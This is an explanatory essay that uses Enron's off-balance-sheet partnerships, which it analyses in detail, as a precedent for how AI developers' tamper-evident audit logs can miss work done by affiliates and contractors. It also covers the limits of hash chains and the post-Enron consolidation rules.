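# Enron's off-balance-sheet entities as a precedent for AI development kept off a developer's books through affiliates

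## Reporting boundaries, tamper-evident logs and the Enron case in outline

Enron was a US energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. For several years it had kept debts and losses out of its published accounts by placing them in partnerships and similar entities, which Enron and its auditors treated as independent even though Enron employees ran some of them. Accounting standard-setters later rewrote the rules on which entities a company must include in its accounts.

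Developers of advanced AI face a comparable question about their logs. They may have to record training runs, safety tests and decisions to release a model in a form that nobody can quietly alter, but subsidiaries, cloud partners, acquired teams and contractors do some of the work. A company's reporting boundary separates the organisations and activities it must record and report from those it need not. If a piece of work falls outside that boundary, the log will not cover it, however carefully the entries are kept.

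### How a hash-chained log works

A log is tamper-evident if anyone checking it can detect that an entry was later changed or deleted. The usual way to build one is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function calculates from the data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one.

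*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small working version for language models. The training software writes an entry whenever a run starts, a test finishes or the software saves a copy of the model (a "checkpoint"). People add approvals by hand, as well as waivers that permit departures from the normal controls. The program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint. The first entry, which has no predecessor, uses a fixed word instead.

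A log on this pattern might look like this. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters; the function that Ojewale and colleagues use produces 64-character ones.

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training of model M starts on dataset version 3 | (fixed word) | 5c1e |
| 2 | Training ends; software saves checkpoint M-1 | 5c1e | 90ab |
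| 3 | Safety test of M-1: 14 failures in 200 cases | 90ab | 3e7f |
| 4 | Risk officer waives the pass mark for a small pilot | 3e7f | d204 |
| 5 | Release manager approves M-1 for the pilot | d204 | 71b8 |

Suppose someone edits entry 3 to read 4 failures instead of 14. An auditor who recomputes the entry's fingerprint gets, say, c65d, but the log has 3e7f. If the editor also replaces 3e7f with c65d, the auditor can still detect the change because entry 4 records 3e7f as the fingerprint of the entry before it. Deleting entry 3 is also detectable, because entry 4 would still contain a fingerprint that matches no remaining entry.

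Someone who controls the storage can change entry 3 and recompute entries 4 and 5 so that everything matches again, or can delete entry 5. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening for AI agents, points out that the front part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks just like one that was always short. The remedy is to lodge the latest fingerprint and the number of entries with someone outside the company. A regulator who holds a note reading "five entries, 71b8" can detect either change.

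Publishing such fingerprints is cheap. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) posted them to a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events. On artificial workloads, their full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history they tried, with no false alarms. Such protection seems rare for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Only two of the approaches surveyed in *Auditable Agents* (2026) had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records of any kind.

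### The event that nobody enters

Suppose that between entries 3 and 4, an outside contractor runs a second safety test on M-1 and gets a much worse result, 60 failures in 200. The contractor emails the figures to one manager, and nobody records them in the log.

The log still has five entries. The auditor recomputes them and they all match, as does the regulator's note. Nobody has altered anything, but anyone who relies on the log will be badly misled about what the company knew about M-1 when it approved the pilot.

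Better cryptography can't prove that a log is complete, as Zhao (2026) shows with a short proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose a log records five events. In one possible history, those five are everything that happened. In another, there was a sixth, and whoever keeps the log left it out. The log is identical in both, so any rule that relies on the log alone must reach the same verdict in both. The claim that the log contains everything relevant is true in the first history and false in the second, so a rule that is never wrong can answer neither yes nor no. Signatures and fingerprints lodged with an outsider don't help, because the missing event changes none of them.

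Zhao's proof concerns claims that companies make about AI agents, such as "a person approves every external email", but the reasoning applies equally to the contractor's test. The proof uses a simplified model in which the keeper of the log may omit events but never invents them, and outside witnesses are always accurate. Both assumptions make the auditor's job easier, so the result on omissions still holds without them.

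A second record that the log's keeper doesn't write would settle the matter. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log that passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which all the firm's external email must pass through, recorded four. Zhao made up the example for teaching, but also cites a recent preprint whose experiment supports the same conclusion. A hash chain kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the proof predicts this result, at least for the omissions.

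Financial auditors have long tested separately for *occurrence*, whether the recorded events happened, and *completeness*, whether every event that should have been recorded was. To test completeness, an auditor starts outside the books, for example with a confirmation from a third party, and looks for the matching entry. A hash chain can help show whether a log has been altered, but an unaltered log can still be incomplete.

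The people who build these logs mostly acknowledge this limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal, since their guarantees cover only the events that reach the recorder, not whether all events reach it. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes another logging system, gives the same caveat and adds that the system does not check whether recorded entries are true. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain establishes a timeline that is "complete relative to the stored log", but this means only that the timeline includes everything in the log. Their software records a training run only if somebody has added a few lines of code to the training script.

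A log can be judged complete only once somebody has decided what it should record. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that the older logging standards can protect existing entries, and one of them can reveal messages lost on the way to the log, but users must specify separately which activities have to produce an entry. The five-entry log above, for example, is incomplete only if it was supposed to include the contractor's test.

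### What consolidated accounts are for

Accountants faced this problem before AI developers did. A large company is rarely a single legal body. It owns subsidiaries, holds shares in joint ventures and sets up partnerships, and each of these can borrow money and own property in its own name. Consolidation means combining another entity's assets, debts and results with the company's own in one set of accounts, so that investors can see the whole business. The US rule dates from 1959 and presumes that consolidated accounts are more meaningful than separate ones, and that they are usually necessary when one company has a controlling financial interest in another.

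A company would want a debt to be on another entity's books mainly because lenders, share analysts and credit-rating agencies judge the company by ratios that leave such debts out.

For example, a company with assets of $100 million and debts of $40 million might want a power plant costing $50 million. It sets up a special-purpose entity (a company, trust or partnership with one narrow job) to own the plant. An outside investor puts in $1.5 million and a bank lends the entity the other $48.5 million. The company's reported debts equal 40% of its assets if it leaves the entity out of its accounts, and 59% ($88.5 million against $150 million) if it consolidates the entity. The plant and the loan are the same either way, and a company that has guaranteed the loan, as sponsors often do, will bear nearly all of the loss if the plant fails.

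The amount is $1.5 million because that is 3% of the entity's assets. Under accounting practice in Enron's day, a sponsor could keep an entity off its books if independent outsiders controlled the entity and had at least that much really at risk.

Enron's motives were much like those in the example. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), who investigated Enron's dealings with these entities for its board, explain in *Report of Investigation* that the company was moving into new businesses that needed a lot of money early and would earn little at first. More borrowing would have threatened the good credit rating that its energy trading depended on, and issuing new shares would have lowered earnings per share. Using outside entities avoided both problems.

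Using off-balance-sheet entities was not improper in itself. William Powers, the law school dean who chaired the inquiry, told senators in February 2002 that Enron could have kept the debts off its balance sheet within the rules if it had structured the transactions correctly (Senate Commerce Committee, *Collapse of Enron*, 2005).

### Enron, 1997 to 2001

Enron began in 1985 as a merger of two gas pipeline operators and became a trading company during the 1990s, when it was already using special-purpose entities in many parts of its business. The outside entities that brought it down date from November 1997, when its finance group, under Andrew Fastow, used an entity called Chewco, run by one of Fastow's subordinates, to keep a large investment partnership and its debts out of Enron's accounts. From June 1999 to June 2001 Enron did more than 20 deals with two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2,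 which Fastow managed while he was Enron's chief financial officer. In 2000 and 2001 it used another set of entities, the Raptors, to avoid reporting losses on its investments. Enron's share price peaked at $90 on 17 August 2000, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

Enron collapsed in less than seven weeks. On 16 October 2001 it announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity (assets minus debts), both connected with LJM2. On 8 November it said it would restate its accounts back to 1997 to include Chewco, the investment partnership and an entity linked to LJM1. The restatement added between $561 million and $711 million to its reported debt in each year from 1997 to 2000, and cut its reported 1999 profit of $893 million by $248 million. The profit cuts for the four years total $508 million; the Los Angeles Times'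 *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* puts the total over nearly five years at almost $600 million. By 30 November the shares cost 26 cents. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December, and more than 6,000 of its 21,000 employees lost their jobs.

Much of this account comes from Powers and colleagues, who were themselves Enron directors. One of them had chaired the board's finance committee while the deals went through. They could not compel anyone to testify, and Fastow refused to answer most of their questions. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, called their conclusions self-serving. The restatement figures are more reliable, since Enron published them itself after it and Andersen had re-examined the Chewco deal.

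The restatement is the part of the story that bears most closely on logs. Nobody had to find a forged entry to arrive at it. The loans had been real all along, and they were other entities' debts on paper. What changed in November 2001 was the answer to the question of which entities belonged in Enron's accounts. Had Enron kept its ledger as a hash chain from 1997, every entry would have verified, and the debts would still have been missing. (The $1.2 billion equity cut was a different sort of failure, mostly errors in Enron's own accounting, and a hash chain would have preserved those errors faithfully.)

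### Whose log?

When a contractor runs a safety test for a developer, the test could be recorded in the contractor's log, the developer's, both or neither. Ojewale and colleagues observe that no single organisation controls the whole life of a language model, and they suggest a way to connect separate logs. The outside party publishes a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with a few harmless details such as a model version number. An auditor can then check the link without seeing confidential material. This seems workable where the outside party keeps a log and is willing to publish the reference, but it leaves open who must do these things.

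Existing rules can leave gaps. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system. Some US state laws cover a developer's affiliates, roughly meaning companies under common control, but contractors usually aren't affiliates.

The problem remains even if auditors look beyond individual models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should examine an AI company's safety practices as a whole, including its governance and its internal use of models, because checking one component in isolation can lead to false conclusions about the rest. That's persuasive, but an auditor of the whole company still has to know which entities count as part of it.

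None of this implies that developers are hiding anything. A company may hire a contractor simply because the contractor is better at the job. Developers could use affiliates to hide AI development, and that possibility should be guarded against, but claiming that it has or hasn't happened requires first searching company filings, court cases, regulators' actions and press reports. The search would take some patience, because a disclosure can be detailed and still unclear. Enron's public filings disclosed the LJM partnerships and gave a fair amount of detail about the deals, yet Powers and colleagues still judged that the disclosures failed to convey what was going on.

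## How Enron's outside entities hid debts and losses

Enron used some outside entities to hold assets and debts that it wanted off its balance sheet. Others signed contracts promising to cover losses on Enron's investments, so that its reported profit did not fall when the investments lost value. Both uses worked only if Enron could treat the entity as an independent business under the consolidation rule then in force.

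*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is a useful check on the figures in Powers and colleagues. It draws on more than a million subpoenaed pages. The two accounts broadly agree on how the deals worked but differ on a few amounts.

### The three-percent test

Under the accounting rules for ordinary companies, a company that held most of the votes in another normally consolidated it. If two owners had an equal say in a venture, neither consolidated it. Each reported its share of the venture's profit or loss, and the venture's debts appeared on neither owner's balance sheet.

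Votes are a poor guide to who controls a special-purpose entity. It may have very little equity, and its charter and contracts usually settle most of what it can do in advance, leaving its owners little to vote on. Accountants had developed a separate rule for these entities piece by piece, much of it from deals in which an entity bought a building or equipment and leased it to a single company. Enron leased its Houston headquarters this way. According to Powers and colleagues, accountants had no agreed definition of a special-purpose entity.

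By the late 1990s the presumption was that whoever set up an entity, or transferred assets to it, had to consolidate it. The sponsor could avoid this only by passing the three-percent test, which required independent equity of at least 3% and independent control. The equity had to stay at risk until the transaction ended, so an investment did not count if a guarantee, a letter of credit or a promised return protected it. If the entity returned money to the investor and the remaining equity fell below the minimum, the investor had to put more in. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, regarded 3% as a minimum and thought some deals needed more.

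The control condition was vaguer. Accountants compared the investors' rights, and neither majority ownership nor day-to-day management was decisive. They presumed that the general partner, who manages the partnership, controlled it. A sponsor could rebut the presumption by showing that the other partners had real power, such as a right to dismiss the general partner without giving a reason.

### Chewco, step by step

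In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS $250 million in cash. Because they controlled JEDI jointly, Enron reported its share of JEDI's gains and losses but left the partnership's debt off its balance sheet. Powers and colleagues do not object to that treatment.

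By 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS, its partner in JEDI, to join a new partnership twice the size, but thought the fund would not invest in both. It agreed to buy CalPERS out of JEDI for $383 million. Unless it found a new partner to share control, Enron would then have to include JEDI's assets and debt on its own balance sheet.

Enron's finance group therefore set up Chewco to buy the stake. Fastow first proposed to manage Chewco himself, but lawyers told him that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow and was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, took the job.

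Enron closed the purchase in November. Two banks lent the whole $383 million, and Enron guaranteed the loans. Chewco had no equity at this point, and an Enron employee controlled it. The Enron staff who worked on the deal understood that it failed the test and planned to replace the loans before the end of the year with financing that would pass.

The December version had three parts.

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount | Who stood behind it |
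|---|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays Bank | $240 million | Enron, which guaranteed it |
| Advance from JEDI | $132 million | JEDI's own funds |
| Equity from Chewco's partners | $11.5 million | Supposedly, independent investors |

Enron was liable for the largest part of the $383 million price, and about a third came from the partnership in which Chewco was buying a stake. Only the $11.5 million from Chewco's partners counted toward the three-percent test. Three percent of the price was $11.49 million, so they cleared the minimum by about $10,000.

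Enron and Kopper had looked for outside investors and found none. Kopper put in $125,000, and Barclays provided the other $11.4 million through two shell companies, Big River and Little River, as what the parties called "equity loans". The documents resembled loan agreements, but they used the words "certificates" and "funding agreements", and the shells paid "yield" instead of interest. This wording let Barclays treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say this wasn't unusual in such financing at the time.

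Barclays still wanted to be sure of getting its money back, so it required the two shells to set aside $6.58 million in cash, which they did not have. JEDI had recently sold an energy company, and Chewco's share of the proceeds was $16.6 million. On 30 December 1997, JEDI wired $6.58 million of that share to Barclays, under a letter that Kopper and an Enron officer had signed.

Money secured by cash isn't at risk, so it can't count towards the 3%:

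| | Amount | Share of $383 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equity required | $11.49 million | 3.0% |
| Equity claimed | $11.5 million | 3.0% |
| Less cash reserves held for Barclays | $6.58 million | 1.7% |
| Most that could have been at risk | $4.92 million | 1.3% |

Excluding Kopper's $125,000 as well, because an Enron employee was hardly an independent owner, leaves about $4.8 million. That figure still counts the unsecured part of Barclays' money as equity. If the Barclays money was simply a loan, Chewco had no independent equity.

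Because Chewco failed the test, Enron should have consolidated it. Enron would then have had no independent partner sharing control of JEDI, so it should have consolidated JEDI too. A $6.6 million shortfall in Chewco's equity therefore meant that several hundred million dollars of debt belonged on Enron's balance sheet.

Powers and colleagues could not find out why Chewco's equity was not set up correctly. Enron had every reason to get it right, and $6.6 million was a small sum for a company of its size. Kopper, the accountant responsible (Ben Glisan) and the auditor Arthur Andersen all declined to discuss it. The remaining possible explanations were carelessness and employees putting their own interests first. When Enron bought Chewco out in March 2001, Kopper and a friend to whom he had transferred part of his stake had received about $10.5 million on their $125,000 investment.

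### What the restatement changed

Enron's November 2001 restatement covered Chewco, JEDI and Swap Sub, an entity that belonged to the LJM1 partnership. Powers and colleagues give the effect of each on Enron's net income. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the final column is calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Debt added | Profit first reported | Cut from Chewco and JEDI | Cut from Swap Sub | Profit after both cuts |
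|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 711 | 105 | 28 | none | 77 |
| 1998 | 561 | 703 | 133 | none | 570 |
| 1999 | 685 | 893 | 153 | 95 | 645 |
| 2000 | 628 | 979 | 91 | 8 | 880 |

All of the added debt came from Chewco and JEDI. Shareholders' equity also fell, by $258 million in 1997 and by $754 million in 2000. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations puts the loss from consolidating Chewco at $500 million. The table shows $405 million for Chewco and JEDI over the four years and $508 million for all three entities, so the Senate figure probably includes Swap Sub.

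Moving JEDI's debt onto Enron's books reduced Enron's reported profit, probably in part because JEDI held 12 million Enron shares. A company generally can't count a rise in its own share price as income, because a higher share price would then raise its profits. Enron nevertheless recorded part of the rise in JEDI's Enron shares as income, using a formula that it and Andersen had apparently developed. Andersen's papers show $126 million of this income in the first quarter of 2000 alone. When the same shares lost about $94 million in the first quarter of 2001, Enron did not record its share of the loss. Powers and colleagues could find no basis on which both treatments made sense.

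Enron also charged Chewco $10 million up front for guaranteeing the Barclays loan, which was paid with cash from JEDI. Enron counted the whole fee as income that December, although accounting rules generally required it to spread such a fee over the life of the guarantee.

### LJM1 and the Rhythms hedge

Fastow's LJM partnerships, which the board had approved, began with an attempt to protect Enron's profit on a stock. In March 1998 Enron paid $10 million for 5.4 million shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet service provider. Rhythms went public in April 1999 at $21 a share and closed its first day of trading at $69. By May Enron's stake was worth about $300 million, but Enron had agreed not to sell before the end of the year.

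Enron valued its stake in Rhythms at market price every quarter and counted each rise or fall as profit or loss, so a drop in the share price would reduce its earnings. The usual protection is a hedge, in which an outside party with enough money to cover the loss agrees to bear it for a fee. Hedging a stake this large, in shares this hard to trade, would have been impossible or prohibitively expensive.

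Enron did have an unused gain elsewhere. It held contracts to buy its own shares at a fixed price, and the price had since risen. It couldn't report that gain as income, but Fastow and Glisan saw that the shares could back a hedge. The deal closed on 30 June 1999, and it went like this:

1. Enron transferred 3.4 million of its own shares to LJM1. They were worth $276 million at the market price. LJM1 could not sell most of them for four years, so the parties valued them at $168 million. LJM1 gave Enron a note promising to pay $64 million.
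2. LJM1 moved 1.6 million of the shares, and $3.75 million in cash, into a new entity called Swap Sub. LJM1 had raised the cash by selling some of the Enron shares.
3. Swap Sub gave Enron the right to sell it the Rhythms shares at $56 each in June 2004. The parties valued this right at $104 million, which together with the $64 million note matches the $168 million in step 1.

The Los Angeles Times' *CFO's Deals Detailed by Enron* described the swap as moving the Rhythms risk from Enron to LJM1. It did so on paper, but Swap Sub had little to pay with except Enron shares, all of which had come from Enron. If Rhythms fell and Enron's shares held up, Enron's hedge would pay out in Enron's own stock. If both fell, Swap Sub would be unable to pay. The head of Enron's research group said his analysts put the chance of a default at 68% when the accounting staff asked them in early 2000.

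Swap Sub also failed the three-percent test. It owed $104 million on the Rhythms promise and had assets of about $84 million, so its equity was roughly minus $20 million. Andersen later told Congress that it had made an error here. Some of its calculations used the full market price of the Enron shares, ignoring the discount. Valued that way, Swap Sub had assets of about $134 million and equity of $30 million, so whether it belonged in Enron's accounts depended on how that one block of shares was valued.

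The Senate subcommittee reports that LJM1 was to pay Enron $50 million, while Powers and colleagues report $64 million. The difference is probably due to timing, because the parties increased the note in late July or early August, after the board had voted and the deal had closed. Nobody Powers and colleagues interviewed could explain why the note was increased.

Enron ended the hedge in the spring of 2000 on terms that heavily favored the other side. It gave up rights worth $207 million and about $27 million in cash, and it received shares worth $234 million at full price but only about $161 million after a discount for the sale restriction. Fastow's family foundation had put $25,000 into a partnership that bought into the deal shortly before. The foundation received $4.5 million about two months later.

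### Sales that came back

LJM2, formed in October 1999, was much larger, with about 50 outside investors who committed a total of $394 million. Its official purpose was to buy assets that Enron wanted to sell. One Enron director told the Senate subcommittee that it was meant to be an "empty bucket" for those assets.

Shortly before two quarterly reporting dates in late 1999, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to the LJM partnerships, and it later bought five of them back. On 21 December 1999, it sold LJM2 a 75% interest in one of the five, a power plant under construction at Nowa Sarzyna in Poland. Enron recorded a gain of about $16 million and kept the plant off its year-end balance sheet. The plant's lenders required Enron to hold at least 47.5% of the equity and had waived this only until the end of March 2000. On 29 March, Enron and a partnership linked to it bought out LJM2, which earned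 a return of about 25%.

A company can also take a business off its books by selling a small part of it. Enron owned 65% of a company building a power plant at Cuiaba in Brazil and could appoint three of its four directors. In September 1999 it sold 13% to LJM1 for $11.3 million, along with the right to appoint one director. Enron still owned a majority, but took the position that it no longer controlled the company and so did not have to consolidate it. Not consolidating the company allowed Enron to record $65 million of income on a related gas contract in the second half of 1999. LJM1 never appointed its director. In August 2001, after serious technical problems at the plant, Enron bought the 13% back for $14.4 million.

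One Enron employee said Fastow had told her there was a clear understanding that Enron would buy LJM1 out if no other buyer appeared. If so, LJM1's money was never at risk and Enron should have consolidated the plant company all along. Others gave more innocent explanations, and Powers and colleagues could not determine which account was right. Such a promise is hard to audit because it need not be written down.

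In another sale, Enron may have lent the buyer the money. LJM2 paid $32.5 million in December 1999 for the riskiest slice of a pool of Enron's loans, which no outsider would buy. Two days earlier, an entity linked to Enron had lent LJM2 $38.5 million. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2002, Senator Peter Fitzgerald argued that Enron had in effect been borrowing through these partnerships and reporting the money as earnings. The amounts and dates of this sale are consistent with his argument.

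### Raptor I: a hedge with itself

The four Raptors, built on the Rhythms idea, did the most damage to Enron's published results. Enron reported its large portfolio of stakes in other businesses at market price each quarter, and it wanted a way to offset the losses if those stakes fell in value.

Raptor I centred on a special-purpose entity called Talon, created in April 2000. LJM2 put in $30 million in cash as the independent equity. Enron put in $1,000, a $50 million promissory note, and its own shares and contracts for shares with a market value of $537 million. Talon agreed not to sell the shares for three years, so Enron transferred them at a discount of about 35%, or $187 million. In return, Talon gave Enron a $400 million note.

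With its shares valued at the discounted price, Talon had assets of about $430 million. It owed Enron $400 million, which left $30 million, the amount LJM2 had contributed. But when Enron calculated how much loss Talon could cover, it valued the same shares at their full market price and got $217 million. Nearly all of Talon's capacity to protect Enron came from the discount Enron had given it.

The people who designed the deal understood that LJM2 had to recover its investment with a profit before Talon signed any hedge, though they left this out of the Talon documents. LJM2 was to receive $41 million or a 30% annual return, whichever was greater. To supply the cash, Enron paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell it about 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each, when the market price was $68. In effect, Enron was betting on a steep fall in its own share price. Powers and colleagues saw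 little commercial sense in the purchase except as a way to get money to LJM2. In August 2000, Fastow and Enron's chief accountant settled the option early. Talon returned $4 million to Enron and still paid LJM2 its $41 million.

LJM2 had now received $41 million on a $30 million investment in under four months. The accounts treated all of the $41 million as profit rather than repayment, so the original $30 million still counted as equity at risk. Fastow was franker with LJM2's investors, telling them in April 2001 that the partnership "had already received its return of and on capital". LJM2's only remaining interest in Talon was essentially the chance to receive the $30 million a second time when Talon closed.

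Talon then agreed to pay Enron for any fall in a set of investments worth about $734 million, and to keep any gains. Enron and LJM2 reached many of these agreements in mid-September 2000 but dated them 3 August. Shares in Avici Systems, one of the largest holdings, reached their all-time high of $162.50 on 3 August and had fallen to about $95 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses that had already happened. An independent counterparty would have refused, but LJM2 had already been paid and had little reason to object.

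The weakness of the hedge shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose that Enron's investments lose $200 million. Using Talon's opening figures, and treating the share contracts as if they were shares:

| Enron's share price | Talon's Enron shares | Most Talon can pay after its $400 million note | Part of the $200 million loss left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $537 million | $217 million | none |
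| Down 20% | $430 million | $110 million | $90 million |
| Down 40% | $322 million | $2 million | $198 million |

Enron's share price was likely to fall when its investments did, because the price partly reflected the value of those investments. So the protection would run out when it was needed. Even in the top row, no outsider bears the loss, because Talon pays with shares that Enron gave it. Enron's shareholders are $200 million worse off whatever the income statement shows.

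Raptor III was even more fragile. It protected Enron against a fall in the value of The New Power Company, an electricity retailer that Enron had created, but its only real asset was stock in that company. The shares closed at $27 on their first day of trading in October 2000 and were below $10 by mid-November.

As both sets of prices fell, Enron propped up the Raptors. In October 2000 it promised to compensate Talon if Enron's shares fell below $81, so Enron now bore the risk of a fall in the shares that were supposed to protect it from losses. In December it had the four Raptors guarantee each other for 45 days, which carried them past the year-end. By late March 2001 the shortfall had reached $504 million. Enron linked the four more permanently and added contracts for millions more of its own shares, which cut the loss it had to report for that quarter to $36.6 million.

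Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001, which led to the $544 million charge it announced in October ($710 million before tax). The Senate subcommittee mentions an $800 million charge, the amount directors heard about earlier in October.

Powers and colleagues also calculated what Enron's pre-tax profits would have been without the Raptors, excluding the charge for closing them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

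| Quarter | Reported | Without the Raptors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2000 | 364 | 295 | 69 |
| October to December 2000 | 286 | loss of 176 | 462 |
| January to March 2001 | 536 | 281 | 255 |
| April to June 2001 | 530 | 490 | 40 |
| July to September 2001 | loss of 210 | loss of 461 | 251 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 | 1,077 |

Without the Raptors, Enron's profit over the five quarters would have been 72% lower. Almost $1 billion of the difference was losses on investments, and the rest was mostly interest that the Raptors owed Enron. This comparison assumes that Enron would have done nothing else to limit its losses. It might have sold some of the investments earlier if it had been forced to report their effect on its earnings.

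### Broken rules or exploited ones?

One could argue that Enron shows the need to enforce the existing rule, by checking documents and punishing people who lie, rather than to change it. Chewco and Swap Sub both broke that rule. A competent reviewer who had the letter of 30 December 1997 could have shown within an hour that Chewco was short of equity, and Enron would have consolidated it from the start.

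Enron restated its accounts because two structures, including Chewco, failed the three-percent test. The facts that disqualified Chewco had been in Enron's files for almost four years. Powers and colleagues call the accounting for these two entities "clearly wrong", a phrase they don't use for the Raptors.

Perfect enforcement of the accounting test would have cost Enron a few million dollars and perhaps required a change of manager. If Enron had found an outsider willing to take control and put $11.5 million genuinely at risk, it could have properly kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. Investors would still have seen a balance sheet without $711 million of debt at the end of 1997, and Enron would still have guaranteed $240 million of Chewco's borrowing. Enron might not even have had to replace Kopper. Powers and colleagues thought that the modest limits on his powers in the December documents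 might have satisfied the control condition, and that an employee of his rank might not have counted as Enron anyway.

It is also unclear whether Enron should have consolidated LJM1 and LJM2, two partnerships run by its chief financial officer. Powers and colleagues examined the partnership agreements in detail and concluded that the accounting standards gave no clear answer.

The Raptors are the strongest, though imperfect, case against the enforcement view. Andersen required Enron to recalculate the three-percent test whenever a Raptor signed a new contract, which is one reason the parties dated the Talon hedges on a single day. LJM2's $30 million was in Talon, the calculation met the threshold, and the November restatement did not consolidate any of the Raptors. Yet nobody except Enron had a real stake in the outcome. If Enron had consolidated Talon, both sides of each hedge would have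 been in the same accounts and the gains would have cancelled out.

The Raptors are not a clean case, because Powers and colleagues also believed that the entities appeared to break several accounting rules, or at least raised serious questions under them. They doubted that LJM2's equity was still at risk once LJM2 had received its $41 million, which would mean that the Raptors also failed the three-percent test. But that conclusion depends on an argument about what the payment really was, and Andersen's accountants, who advised on the deal throughout, had accepted that the equity was still at risk. Chewco's auditor needed one more document, whereas the Raptors' auditor had most of the documents and needed to ask who would lose money if the hedge failed.

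That gap seems to me too large to blame on poor enforcement, and the figures for Enron's affiliates as a whole support this view. A presentation to Enron's board in October 2000, which the Senate subcommittee obtained, showed total assets of $60 billion, of which about $27 billion was held by affiliates that Enron did not consolidate. One of these was Whitewing, whose debt Enron backed with $1.4 billion of its own stock, but Enron did not include it in the November 2001 restatement. These figures don't show how much of the $27 billion Enron should have consolidated, but the restatement dealt with only a small part of it. The standard-setters evidently thought the consolidation test itself was at fault, since they soon replaced it.

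A log boundary set by an ownership threshold would have the same weakness. A developer could pay for a training run, direct it and receive the finished model, while an outsider with a small stake formally owned the company that did the work.

Some of Enron's financing didn't depend on the consolidation rule. The Senate subcommittee lists "prepays" among the methods Enron developed to improve its published figures. In these contracts, a customer paid a large sum in advance for gas or other energy that Enron would deliver over several years. Suppose a bank pays $100 million today for future gas, and a matching trade passes the gas and its price risk back to Enron in exchange for fixed payments. The gas deliveries cancel out, leaving Enron with $100 million now and a schedule of repayments. This is a loan, but in the accounts it can look like ordinary energy trading. Consolidating every affiliate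 would not have exposed such a debt, because the contract was already in Enron's own books, recorded as something other than a loan.

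## How the consolidation rules were rewritten after Enron, and how well they worked

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, replaced the three-percent test in January 2003, a little over a year after Enron's bankruptcy. The new rule was Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46), and FASB published a revised version, FIN 46(R), that December. FASB chose to interpret the 1959 consolidation rule rather than replace it, partly because it could issue an interpretation quickly. It began with entities like Enron's in mind, but the final text covered any entity whose controlling party could not be identified from voting rights.

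The new test brought many arrangements into companies' accounts that the old one had left out. Banks then found a cheap way to avoid part of the new test, and FASB changed it again after the 2007–08 financial crisis.

### FIN 46 as a procedure

An accountant applying FIN 46(R) first had to determine whether the entity was a variable interest entity, then who held variable interests in it, and finally which of those holders, if any, was the primary beneficiary and so had to consolidate it.

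An entity could count as a variable interest entity because its equity was too small to finance it without a guarantor or someone else who would bear losses. It could also count because its equity investors lacked any of the usual features of share ownership, which are the power to make decisions by voting, the duty to absorb losses, and the right to profits.

Ratcliffe's explanation of the revised rule in the *Journal of Accountancy* gives 10% of the entity's assets as the general minimum for equity. Equity below that level counted against a company, but the company could still try to show that the equity was enough, for example because an unconnected lender would finance the entity without guarantees. A company could not rely on having more than 10% either, because a risky entity might need 15% or 30% to cover its expected losses.

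The rule also did not count an investor's equity if the entity, or another party involved with it, had given or lent the investor the money or guaranteed the investor's loan.

Next the accountant listed the variable interests, which are stakes whose value rises and falls with the entity's fortunes. These can include shares, guarantees, risky loans and management fees. The holder that would absorb most of the entity's expected losses was its primary beneficiary and consolidated it. If there was no such holder, the primary beneficiary was whoever would receive most of the expected returns. If no holder had most of either, nobody consolidated the entity.

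Chewco would have failed this test, because ten percent of its $383 million price is $38.3 million, more than three times the equity it claimed. Enron had guaranteed most of Chewco's borrowing, so Enron would almost certainly have been the primary beneficiary. Reaching that conclusion would not have required finding the letter of 30 December 1997.

Raptor I is a harder test of the new rules because Enron's auditor had accepted it. LJM2's $30 million was about 7% of Talon's $430 million of assets, below the new minimum. FIN 46(R) also required accountants to reconsider an entity when it returned equity to its investors and left others exposed to losses, and Talon had paid LJM2 $41 million within months. Enron held Talon's $400 million note and had supplied nearly everything Talon owned, so Enron would probably have had to consolidate Talon.

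### What "expected losses" meant

The rule that the party with the losses consolidates is easy to misread, as Dell's financing venture shows. Dell owned 70% of Dell Financial Services, a joint venture with the lender CIT, but did not control it and so left it out of its consolidated accounts. After FIN 46, Dell concluded that it was the primary beneficiary and consolidated the venture, which added $55 million to its assets and liabilities. Yet the partnership agreement gave Dell 70% of the profits and CIT all of the losses, so under a literal reading of the rule, CIT would have consolidated the venture.

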